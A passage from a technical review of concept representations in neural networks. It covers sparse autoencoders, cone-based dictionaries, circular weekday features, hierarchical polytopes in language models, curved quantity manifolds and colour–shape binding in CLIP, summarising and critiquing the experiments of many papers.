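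A third test measured how closely positive multiples of the concept vectors could reproduce each embedding. On the coloured shapes, the new method had an average error of 3.163, compared with 3.162 for the labelled averages and 3.367 for the best baseline. On birds and statements, its error was slightly lower than that of the labelled averages. Vectors can therefore score well on this measure without matching the concepts that people labelled.

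An unsupervised method can also find concepts that have no label. On the full bird dataset, Stein and colleagues' method produced a vector whose top-scoring images showed birds in people's hands. Adding it to the vector for white birds retrieved images of white birds in hands. They named each concept by inspecting its ten highest-scoring images, so these examples still depend on human judgement.

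### The theorem behind the right angles

Stein and colleagues justify the perpendicular subspaces with a theorem that again treats the vectors for combinations as independent Gaussian draws. If we average these vectors for each colour and each shape and subtract the overall mean, each colour vector is nearly perpendicular to each shape vector in a high-dimensional space.

The proof depends only on averaging. The red average and the sphere average both include the red sphere vector, which gives them a positive inner product. Subtracting the overall mean removes almost exactly this amount, because random vectors in high dimensions have nearly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal. An encoder that assigned an unrelated random vector to every combination would produce the same right angles, so right angles are not evidence that an encoder builds combinations from parts. The theorem by Uselis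 and colleagues gives a better reason to expect right angles, though only under idealised conditions.

Another of Stein and colleagues' theorems, about ranking, has a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. The theorem assumes that a red vector and a sphere vector are at right angles, that every red object has a higher cosine with the red vector than any non-red object does, and likewise for spheres. It concludes that the sum of the two vectors ranks red spheres above everything else. But suppose a red sphere has a cosine of 0.5 with each vector, and a red cube has 0.9 with red and 0.2 with sphere. If all blue objects are below 0.5 for red and all cubes are below 0.5 for sphere, the premises hold, yet the red cube totals 1.1 and the red sphere only 1.0. The conclusion needs scores of similar size within each concept, which is close to requiring exact valuations.

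### Searching for log-probabilities

Liu and colleagues used their log-posterior result to design Concept Component Analysis, a modified sparse autoencoder. If an embedding is a linear mixture of log-probabilities, a linear map might recover them, so the encoder does not set negative values to zero. Instead, it normalises its outputs to reduce overfitting.

The other change is to the sparsity penalty. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, an absent concept has activation 0. But a log-probability of 0 means the concept is certainly present, and absent concepts have large negative log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the penalty after a function that behaves like an exponential for negative values, which turns large negative numbers into numbers near zero.

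They trained the method on 200 million tokens of text with five small language models. For the 27 word-pair concepts of Park and colleagues, they trained a linear classifier to estimate each concept's log-probability and compared it with the features found without labels. The correlation was about 0.70 to 0.80 for their best version and 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders.

This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the classifier scores used as the benchmark are also linear. A sparse autoencoder's encoder sets negative values to zero, so a feature that followed the classifier's score exactly before this step could correlate with it less well afterwards. If the scores were normally distributed around zero, this step alone would reduce a perfect correlation to about 0.86.

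Results on practical tasks were less clear. When Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on the features with 4 to 128 examples from each of 113 datasets, the new method often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant. It also did better in nearly all settings on eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, for example by having random letters inserted or names reordered. These changes test robustness, but not whether a method handles new combinations of familiar concepts.

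### Combinations that can only add

Rocchi and colleagues restrict linear combinations of the dictionary vectors to non-negative weights. The points these combinations can reach form a cone. In a plane, for example, the cone of two different vectors is the wedge between them. They argue that sparse autoencoders, non-negative factorisation and models trained on labelled concepts all select such a cone. They also list a method based on perpendicular vectors, but the only restriction they list for it would allow negative weights, so their account fits that method less well.

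A cone can determine the vectors that generate it, but a subspace cannot, because many pairs of vectors span the same plane. A wedge has only two edges, and we can change the vectors along them only in length. If every concept lies along an edge of the cone, the cone determines all the concepts up to scale. Superposition can break this condition. In the earlier example, fur at (0.6, 0.8) lies between water at (1, 0) and snow at (0, 1), so it is not an edge, and removing it would not change the cone.

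Using only non-negative weights also changes what a concept is. In Rajendran and colleagues' definition, an atom can have a high or low valuation, so one atom can separate red from blue, whereas a cone needs separate vectors for red and blue. The cone's vectors are therefore more like the value vectors of an additive decomposition.

Rocchi and colleagues compared the cones with concept bottleneck models, which first predict labelled concepts and then use them to classify the image. They expected the labelled concept directions to lie inside the cone of a good sparse autoencoder. They measured "coverage", the share of these directions that the cone could reproduce, and how well a linear map could predict the labelled concepts' scores from the autoencoder's activations. The table compares trained autoencoders with random ones on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

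| Image encoder | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R² of predicted scores, trained | R² of predicted scores, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Random directions had far higher coverage than learned ones. Rocchi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of structure in a random dictionary. Its vectors point all over the space, so their cone is very wide. For example, three evenly spread vectors in a plane can reach every point of it with non-negative weights. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that researchers should never use coverage alone, and the trained autoencoders did better on the other measures in their study.

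The low coverage of trained autoencoders may also come from comparing two different kinds of vectors. The directions in a concept bottleneck model are the weights that compute a concept's score, while the dictionary vectors of a sparse autoencoder are the parts that add up to the embedding. These vectors would not have to be parallel even if both models had found the same concepts. The high R² in the table is consistent with this, because it depends on scores and not on the angles between vectors.

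Rocchi and colleagues found the best compromise between their measures with about twice as many dictionary vectors as dimensions and intermediate sparsity. None of the six types of autoencoder they tested was best on every measure. They also cite earlier findings that small changes in dictionary size, sparsity or random starting values can produce very different dictionaries with similar error.

### Are the directions atomic?

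Under the linear definition, any one-dimensional concept is an atom. "Blue square" can therefore be an atom, because the sum of a blue vector and a square vector is a single vector. To list a model's basic concepts, however, we need atoms that are also indivisible. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a unique and complete set of indivisible features.

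Their illustration has three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe all nine combinations, with two active for each object. An autoencoder with room for nine features can instead give each combination its own feature, so that only one is active for each object. The usual penalty on total activation also favours one feature per combination. If the blue and square vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, using both at strength 1 gives a total activation of 2, while a single unit vector along their sum needs only √2, or about 1.4.

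An autoencoder can therefore find either parts or combinations, depending on how many features it has. For the adjectives and nouns in MIT-States, an autoencoder with a few hundred features would have to reuse parts, but one with tens of thousands could store whole combinations.

Similar pressure can make one feature absorb part of another. Every dog is an animal, so a photograph of a dog should activate both the "dog" feature and the "animal" feature. But the training loss is lower if the dog vector includes the animal direction and the "animal" feature stays inactive. The "animal" feature then activates for cats and horses but not for dogs, and someone who inspected only its strongest examples might never notice that dogs are missing.

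Larger autoencoders also split features. Leask and colleagues describe a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three features in a larger autoencoder, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The split features might only add finer detail, so they looked for a way to distinguish such features from ones that capture new information.

They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and used two existing autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They then added features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. On GPT-2, adding a feature usually reduced the error if its vector had a cosine below 0.7 with every vector in the smaller autoencoder, because it supplied information the smaller autoencoder had missed. Adding a more similar feature usually increased the error, because the autoencoder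 counted the same information twice. Some of these more similar features resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's features at once, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square".

To look for the parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary vectors of the first. It reconstructed 49,152 vectors from 2,304 features, using about four for each vector. The vector for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. In a test with 1,000 vectors, another language model was given a description of a vector's parts and picked the right vector out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many of the parts also resembled features of smaller autoencoders trained directly on GPT-2.

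The parts explained 55% of the variation in the original vectors, so many large-dictionary features have interpretable structure inside them. The other 45% may include components specific to a single feature, such as one for Einstein alone in addition to those he shares with other scientists. The experiment is strong evidence that a large dictionary is not a list of indivisible concepts, but it doesn't establish that the smaller parts are indivisible.

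Unique atoms are possible under stronger assumptions. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) study concepts arranged in levels, where "bicycle" results from wheels, a frame and handlebars in a suitable arrangement. They prove that if each concept depends on only a few others, and several further conditions hold, the data determine every concept up to reordering and an invertible function of that concept alone. In this model, "bicycle" and "wheel" are both genuine concepts at different levels, and neither is the only correct unit. Filtered datasets can also make the atoms unique, but people must decide what to filter for.

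### New combinations

If sparse autoencoders recover the true concepts, their features should also work on unfamiliar combinations of those concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where the true concepts were known. They allowed only a few concepts to be present at once, mixed them linearly into fewer dimensions than there were concepts, and kept certain combinations out of the training data. A classifier then used the recovered features to predict whether one concept's value was above 0.5. Because the data are sparse and additive, as sparse autoencoders assume, a failure can't be due to a lack of either property.

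The task is solvable. When the researchers supplied the true dictionary and searched for the best sparse weights separately for each input, accuracy on new combinations was about 97%, even with 10,000 concepts. When they learned the dictionary by a classical method and used the same kind of search, accuracy was 92% for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

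More data helped the classical method but not the autoencoders. With 100 concepts, 10 present at a time, in 47 dimensions, the classical method's correlation with the true concepts rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 samples. The autoencoders did not reach that level at any sample size tested.

To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the autoencoders' dictionaries and replaced their encoders with the separate search for each input. This hardly improved the results, so the problem was mostly that the dictionary vectors pointed in the wrong directions. The classical method had the same problem with larger dictionaries. With 5,000 concepts, its vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. No method in the study learned a good dictionary at the scale expected of a large language model.

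In real language models, the differences were small. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracy was 95.8% for the classical method, 95.6% for probes on the original activations and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the classical method scored 92.4% and the probes 92.2%, a gap about as large as the uncertainty. These tests used ordinary held-out text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, so nobody has yet shown that the failure on new combinations also occurs there.

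Using labels is one way to get better parts. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) specifies in advance which concepts each input contains and trains only the decoder. It reports that the resulting vectors generalise to new combinations of concepts in the prompt embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. This fits the results on artificial data, since the labels supply the pattern of active concepts that an ordinary autoencoder has to infer.

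### What the laboratories do now

Two of the labs that did most to develop sparse autoencoders no longer make complete decomposition their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activations and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. The reasons include both urgent safety needs and the difficulty of a complete account, so the shift is only indirect evidence about whether atoms exist.

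Both the autoencoders and the linear maps remain in use. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and present a new variant. Four months later, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), also in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved "lens" that uses one linear map per layer to read concepts from a model's intermediate layers. To build each map, they measure how small changes in a layer's activations affect later computation, average these measurements within clusters of similar activations, and give little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. The lens outputs words or word fragments from the model's vocabulary, so it needs neither human labels nor a newly discovered list of atoms. In preliminary tests, it found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

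## Are one-dimensional atoms enough?

We can split any linear map into its rows, so every concept is mathematically a stack of atoms. But a row doesn't always mean something on its own. A map that outputs a city's latitude and longitude has two rows that are useful separately. For other concepts, the rows mean something only when taken together, so they are atoms just in the mathematical sense.

### Days of the week on a circle

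Suppose a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle. If we number the days from k = 0 for Monday, a two-row concept projects day k to the coordinates cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7).

| Day | k | cos(2πk/7) | sin(2πk/7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
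| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The cosine row gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value. The sine row gives all seven days different values, but puts Thursday between Monday and Tuesday. If the circle also includes times between the days, such as late on Monday, any one-dimensional projection gives some pairs of different times the same value, because a line perpendicular to the projection direction can cross the circle at two points.

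Calculating with days also requires both coordinates. Moving forward one day rotates the circle by a seventh of a turn, which changes the cosine c to 0.62c − 0.78s and the sine s to 0.78c + 0.62s. The choice of these two rows is also arbitrary, since any other pair of perpendicular directions in the plane would describe the circle equally well.

### A test for features that don't split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a way to distinguish such features from stacks of simpler ones. They rotate and shift a feature's coordinates and divide them into two parts. The feature is reducible if some rotation meets one of two conditions:

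- Separability: the two parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- Mixture: some of the inputs lie on a flat set of lower dimension, apart from the rest. Dog breeds might be an example, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

A circle is not separable, because its two coordinates depend on each other however we rotate it. But seven exact points on the circle, one for each day of the week, do meet the mixture condition taken literally, since a line can pass through two of them. Engels and colleagues therefore measure degrees of reducibility. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. Their mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fits inside a narrow band. If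 the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced, the band can hold two, so the index is 2/7, or about 29%. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

This is a test of the data's distribution, so it doesn't always find the parts a person would name. Suppose a model represents people's heights and weights, which are jointly Gaussian. Any Gaussian is separable after a suitable rotation, but if height and weight are correlated, the independent parts are two combinations of them, roughly overall size and build.

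Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and examining what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found circles for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on a combined score of irreducibility. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. They found few other features they could interpret, and don't know whether this is because such features are rare or because their method misses them.

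### Do models use the circles?

Engels and colleagues then gave three models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days: correct out of 49 | Months: correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do the task even though it has the circles. Finding a circle in a model is therefore not evidence that the model calculates with it.

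For the other two models, they tested this by intervention. They fitted a two-row linear map from the representation of a day's name, such as "Monday", to that day's point on a circle. They then moved the point to a different day and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire representation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

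They chose the plane by fitting a circle to labelled days, which might have produced the circular pattern. They therefore repeated the test in layer 8 of Mistral 7B with the plane that the autoencoder had found, fitting only the circle within it. They measured the average log-odds of the original answer over the new one, which are negative when the new answer is more likely. The autoencoder's plane gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fully fitted plane. When applied to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32 and the fully fitted one gave 0.03. The circle is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the fit.

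Mistral 7B also represents intermediate times sensibly. Adding "very early on" before a weekday moves the representation towards the day before, and adding "very late on" moves it towards the day after.

These results contradict the claim that every feature of a language model is one-dimensional, but they are consistent with defining a concept as a linear map, which can have any number of rows. Engels and colleagues call their features linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

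### Categories as polytopes

Categories with several exclusive values also need more than one dimension, because a one-dimensional atom has to put the values in some order, as with the shapes in CLIP. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2024) gives each value its own vector and represents the category as a polytope, the solid shape with these vectors as its corners. For mammal, bird, fish and reptile, the polytope is a tetrahedron.

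They prove that k values need k − 1 dimensions if the model can assign the values any probabilities. For example, if mammal, bird and fish were on one line, no step along the line could make fish more likely without also changing the odds of mammal against bird. The vectors for mammal and bird each have their own meaning, unlike the two rows of the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues would classify such a category as a mixture, and therefore reducible.

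The vectors come from a strict definition of steering. Adding the "animal" vector to a context's representation must make animal words more likely without changing their odds relative to each other. If it made "dog" more likely relative to "eagle", it would represent a blend of "animal" and "mammal". As before, the change in the log-odds of two words is the inner product of the steering vector with the difference between their word vectors. So all animal words must have the same inner product with the "animal" vector, and all other words must share a lower value, which we can set to zero by choosing the origin. Park and colleagues then choose the vector's length so that the projection of every animal word onto it equals the vector itself.

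In a three-dimensional example, let the vector for "animal" be (2, 0, 0), for "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and for "bird" (2, 0, 1). Let the word vectors be (2, 1, −4) for "dog", (2, −4, 1) for "eagle" and (0, 0, 0) for "rock". Adding the animal vector raises the scores of "dog" and "eagle" by 4 each and leaves "rock" unchanged. Adding the mammal vector raises "dog" by 5 and leaves the other two unchanged.

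The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to the animal vector. The step from mammal to bird, (0, −1, 1), is too. Park and colleagues prove that this holds in general if such vectors exist for all the concepts involved:

- The vector for a general concept is at right angles to the step from it to a more specific one.
- It is also at right angles to the difference between two of its subtypes.
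- The step from plant to animal is at right angles to the step from mammal to bird.
- Successive steps down a hierarchy, such as from organism to animal and from animal to mammal, are at right angles to each other.

The proof follows from the definition of steering. If the animal vector were not at right angles to the step from mammal to bird, adding it would change the odds between mammals and birds, which the definition rules out. These angles are measured with the causal inner product, and the same relations do not hold under the ordinary inner product.

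### The WordNet experiment

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words, then projected the remaining words and random words onto it, dividing by the vector's length. The remaining words should score 1 and the random words 0, and on average they came close. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors, so that each word had another word's vector, the remaining words also scored close to 0.

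Steering worked well on average but less well for individual words. Adding the step from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13. It changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.22. The theory requires the reptile-to-mammal odds to stay the same for every pair of words, but a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides them by more than three.

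The cosine between a category's vector and the step to its subcategory was also close to 0, as predicted. This result attracted criticism because right angles are common in spaces with thousands of dimensions.

Two posts on the forum LessWrong make this case. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that Park and colleagues' code finds similar right angles and polytopes for nonsense categories, such as one that contains "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* adds that they also appear with untrained word vectors, and attributes this to the causal inner product, which makes word vectors as close to perpendicular as possible. If there were no more words than dimensions, the vectors would be exactly perpendicular, and the theorem would hold for any made-up hierarchy. (The post's example uses sums of word vectors,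 but the first relation only works with averages.) Gemma-2B has 256,000 words and word fragments in 2,048 dimensions, so the effect is approximate, but random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, typically with cosines of about 0.02.

The overlap between categories can also produce right angles, whatever the words mean. Suppose four word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the parent category's vector is the average of all four, and the child's is the average of two of them. The inner product of the child with the parent is ¼, the same as that of the parent with itself, so the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent.

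Park replied that the first version of the paper did lack baselines, and described new ones. With a randomly chosen parent, the cosine was far from 0, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the result. With shuffled word vectors, the cosine was still near 0 because the categories' words overlapped. The researchers then reduced the overlap by drawing a separate 70% of the words for each category. The shuffled vectors gave cosines of around −0.2, while the real vectors still gave cosines near 0. This is good evidence that the right angles partly reflect meaning. The polytopes are much weaker evidence, since almost any few vectors in a high-dimensional space are the corners of a polytope.

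The critics had also argued that joy and sadness, as opposites, should not be at right angles. Park replied that their plot had left out the vector for joy, and that the two vectors have a cosine of 0.22. That is about ten times the typical value for random vectors, but the critics expected a negative cosine. A positive one fits a theory in which both vectors share a component for "emotion".

Even if the right angles reflect meaning, they don't have to come from the requirements of steering. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* derives word vectors from a model of co-occurrence, and in these vectors the steps from parent to child are also nearly at right angles to the parent, while steps from shuffled parents are not. So word co-occurrence can explain the pattern without any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

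One can also recover hierarchies from atoms without building polytopes. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats one concept as a subtype of another if the first projects strongly onto the second's attribute directions, and reports that the resulting order agrees with WordNet. A search for a more general concept covering both "dog" and "wolf" returned terms such as "predator".

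### Quantities along curves

Models often represent a one-dimensional quantity, such as a year, along a curve rather than a straight line. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found loops for colours and for dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, with the colours in the order of the colour wheel. They also examined GPT-2's representations of years, which lie in almost perfect order along a curve. The weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B bend through a third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

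They prove that distances along such a curve match distances between the values, up to a choice of units, if cosine similarity falls in the right way as nearby values move apart. The match was close for dates, with a correlation of 0.97. It failed for calendar years until they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. This raised the correlation to 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. They chose the scale after the simpler one had failed, so it needs testing on other models.

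Modell and colleagues suggest that models use curves because later layers can then read more from them with a linear map. For example, suppose a model represents a number t by the point (t, t²). The atom (1, 0) still gives t, and the atom (10, −1) gives 10t − t², which is above 24 exactly when t is between 4 and 6. A linear probe with a threshold can therefore detect numbers close to 5, which it couldn't do if the points lay on a straight line.

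Curvature is a greater problem for steering. The step from t to t + 1 is (1, 2t + 1), which depends on t, so no fixed vector adds one to every number. Adding (3, 0) to the point for 2 gives (5, 4), whose first coordinate matches 5 but whose second still matches 2. The steps around the weekday circle also point in different directions. Additive decomposition is unaffected because it gives each value its own vector, and these vectors don't have to lie on a straight line.

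*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies a curve that a model uses in practice. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues a text with a fixed line width, it has to predict when to start a new line, although it isn't directly told how long words are. It keeps track of the number of characters in the current line. A linear probe predicts this number with an R² of 0.985, which looks like strong evidence for a single atom.

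But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the representations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of its variation, and in the first three it resembled a helix. Setting only these six dimensions to their average for a different count changed where the model broke the line. Removing them greatly reduced the model's ability to predict line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions.

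The curve is a compromise between a separate dimension for each count, which would use 150 dimensions, and a single line, which would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. The model also rotates the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a certain offset, which shows how many characters are left. It represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. The probe's high score is therefore little evidence of how the model does the calculation.

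Other models have similar curves. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, three dimensions captured 96.8% of the variation among the average representations for each character count. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variation among individual representations, and 73% after training on the task.

### When no linear map works

The weekday circle and the character curve are both consistent with the linear definition. In each case, every value has its own point b in a small concept space, so Az = b picks out the representations with that value, apart from noise. For the weekdays, A needs two rows. The character counts lie on a curve within a linear subspace, and one row of A is enough to read the count well.

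An attribute doesn't fit the definition unless some linear map assigns the same valuation to inputs that share a value and different valuations to inputs that don't. Suppose a class meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and the model represents the day only by its position on the weekday circle. A linear map would have to send those three days to a single point. They form a triangle, so the only linear map that does this sends the whole plane to one point and can't distinguish any days. A threshold doesn't help, since a straight line can only separate consecutive days from the rest. The two coordinates still determine whether the class meets, but computing this from them requires a nonlinear step. If the model placed the seven days at the corners of a six-dimensional simplex, an atom could separate any group of days from the others.

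It is hard to show that a real model represents an attribute in this nonlinear way. Engels and colleagues leave open whether language models use any representations that have to be nonlinear. A failed probe is weak evidence because it may target the wrong quantity, as happened with probes for black and white pieces in Othello. Gurnee and colleagues also made little progress with probes at first, and later concluded that they had chosen quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of position and line width. A convincing counterexample would need both interventions showing that the model uses the attribute and evidence that no linear map recovers it from the layer where the model uses it.

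## Which combinations does adding directions fail to capture?

So far, almost every input has contained a single object. With two objects, a sum of value vectors can lose information that no probe can get back. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere would have the representation

m + v_red + v_cube + v_blue + v_sphere.

As with Andreas's sequences of shapes, adding directions would give the same sum for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere as for one of a blue cube and a red sphere. The sum doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape, and keeping track of this is the binding problem. Researchers use the term "bag of concepts" for a representation that records colours and shapes without linking them.

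A scene can also be represented as a sum of one vector per object. In the earlier worked example, the encoder gave (4, 1) for a red cube, (4, 3) for a red sphere, (2, 1) for a blue cube and (2, 5) for a blue sphere. A red cube with a blue sphere therefore sums to (6, 6), and a blue cube with a red sphere to (6, 4). The difference, (0, 2), is the vector d that measured how far the encoder was from additive. If we replace the four vectors with their additive approximations, both scenes become (6, 5). So in a sum of objects, the additive approximation discards all the information about binding.

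Binding is therefore evidence against additive decomposition into colours and shapes, but not against linear readability, because the second coordinate still separates the two scenes.

### Does CLIP bind colours to shapes?

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak et al., 2022) tested CLIP on computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. The model had to choose the right label for each image from five options. With one object, it was right 92% of the time on the combinations set aside to test generalisation. With two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong options included "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and accuracy fell to 31%.

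Random guessing would score 20%. A model that treats the picture as a bag of concepts would score about 33%, because it could rule out the two options that name a colour or shape missing from the picture and guess among the other three. CLIP's mistakes fit this pattern, since 98% of them had either the colour or the shape right. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 87% on the training combinations but lowered it to 0.25% on new ones, so the model had memorised labels instead of learning to bind colours to shapes.

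Adding word vectors also discards word order, so "cube behind sphere" and "sphere behind cube" have the same sum. A picture of a cube behind a sphere also shows a sphere in front of a cube, so both "behind" and "in front of" fit the picture. A model that adds word vectors should therefore pick the right relation half the time and the right order in half of those cases, for an accuracy of 25%. The additive model that Lewis and colleagues trained scored 25.5%.

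These tests compare an image with a caption, so a failure could mean either that the embeddings lack the binding or that the comparison misses it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) separates these possibilities with two tests. In the first, CLIP chose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. In the second, linear probes trained on images alone or captions alone predicted the attribute of one particular object in a two-object scene.

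| Dataset | Correct caption over swapped one | Probe on images | Probe on captions | Correct caption after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

The two PUG datasets contain rendered images of animals. In PUG:SPAR, an animal's attributes depend on its side of the picture, which gives probes a shortcut. PUG:SPARE removes that shortcut, and the probes did well on both datasets.

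With only a bag of concepts, a probe could narrow the answer to the two colours in the scene and then guess, so the baseline for the probes is about 50%. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to identify which attributes were present. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for captions. Both results are worse than CLIP's but above 50%, so an encoder can retain some binding even when its training doesn't require it.

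Another of their tests is less convincing. The probe had to detect a single red sphere among many green spheres and red cubes, and it stayed above 80% accuracy with up to 35 objects. But a bag of concepts that kept exact counts could pass this test, because the number of red things minus the number of cubes is a weighted sum that equals 1 if the red sphere is there and 0 if it isn't.

CLIP compares embeddings by their inner product, so each caption acts as a reading direction for the image. The probes show that good reading directions exist, but the caption embeddings don't provide them. Koishigarina and colleagues trained one matrix to transform the caption embeddings, using swapped captions as wrong answers, and left CLIP itself unchanged. The last column of the table shows that this small change is enough for CLIP to choose correctly. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark of real photographs, the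 same method raised accuracy on swapped captions from 62% to 74%, but made classification of single objects slightly worse. CLIP's poor choice of captions therefore reflects a mismatch between its two encoders and is not evidence against linear readability or additivity in the image encoder.

In *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) explain why training can leave such a mismatch. They model a caption as a sequence of words that depend on content shared with the image. Their idealised version of CLIP's training pulls each caption's embedding towards that of its image and spreads the embeddings out. They prove that some text encoders achieve both perfectly and still give a caption the same embedding when two of its concepts are swapped. These encoders have the same training loss as ones that give the swapped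 caption a different embedding. They prove similar results for replacing a concept and for adding one.

The theorem proves that such encoders exist, but not that training finds them. They can't exist for two captions that both occur in training with clearly different images, because one embedding can't match both sets of images. So the problem should be worst for captions such as "a bulb in the grass", whose swapped versions are rare, and adding swapped captions to the training data is a sensible remedy.

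### Where the binding sits

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, looked for the binding in CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes. On PUG:SPARE, when an object's vector could depend on its position, a sum of one vector per object explained 84% of the variation among images and 92% among captions. Sums of single-concept vectors explained 71% and 84%, though the image figure drops to 30% if position is ignored. By this measure, a bag of concepts seems to describe CLIP rather well.

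They then subtracted parts of the image embeddings and trained new probes on what remained. Subtracting the concept vectors reduced accuracy at recognising single concepts from 94% to 5%, but accuracy at recognising whole objects only from 96% to 85%. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both to 2% or less. As the (6, 6) and (6, 4) example would lead us to expect, the binding is in the small remainder.

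The object vectors can be added and removed like value vectors. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted one object's vector from the representation of a CLEVR scene and added another's, the result matched the intended new scene every time. So CLIP's representation of a scene is close to a sum of object vectors, even though the object vectors are not themselves sums of concept vectors.

CLIP's remainder seems to follow no simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on objects left out of training. Probes on the predicted image embeddings recognised single concepts more than 80% of the time once training covered over 30% of the objects, but never recognised whole objects more than 20% of the time. If each combination has its own arbitrary remainder, there is little to make the image and text encoders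 agree on a combination that neither has seen. Uselis and colleagues suggest this as a likely cause of the mismatch, though a different kind of prediction method might still find a rule.

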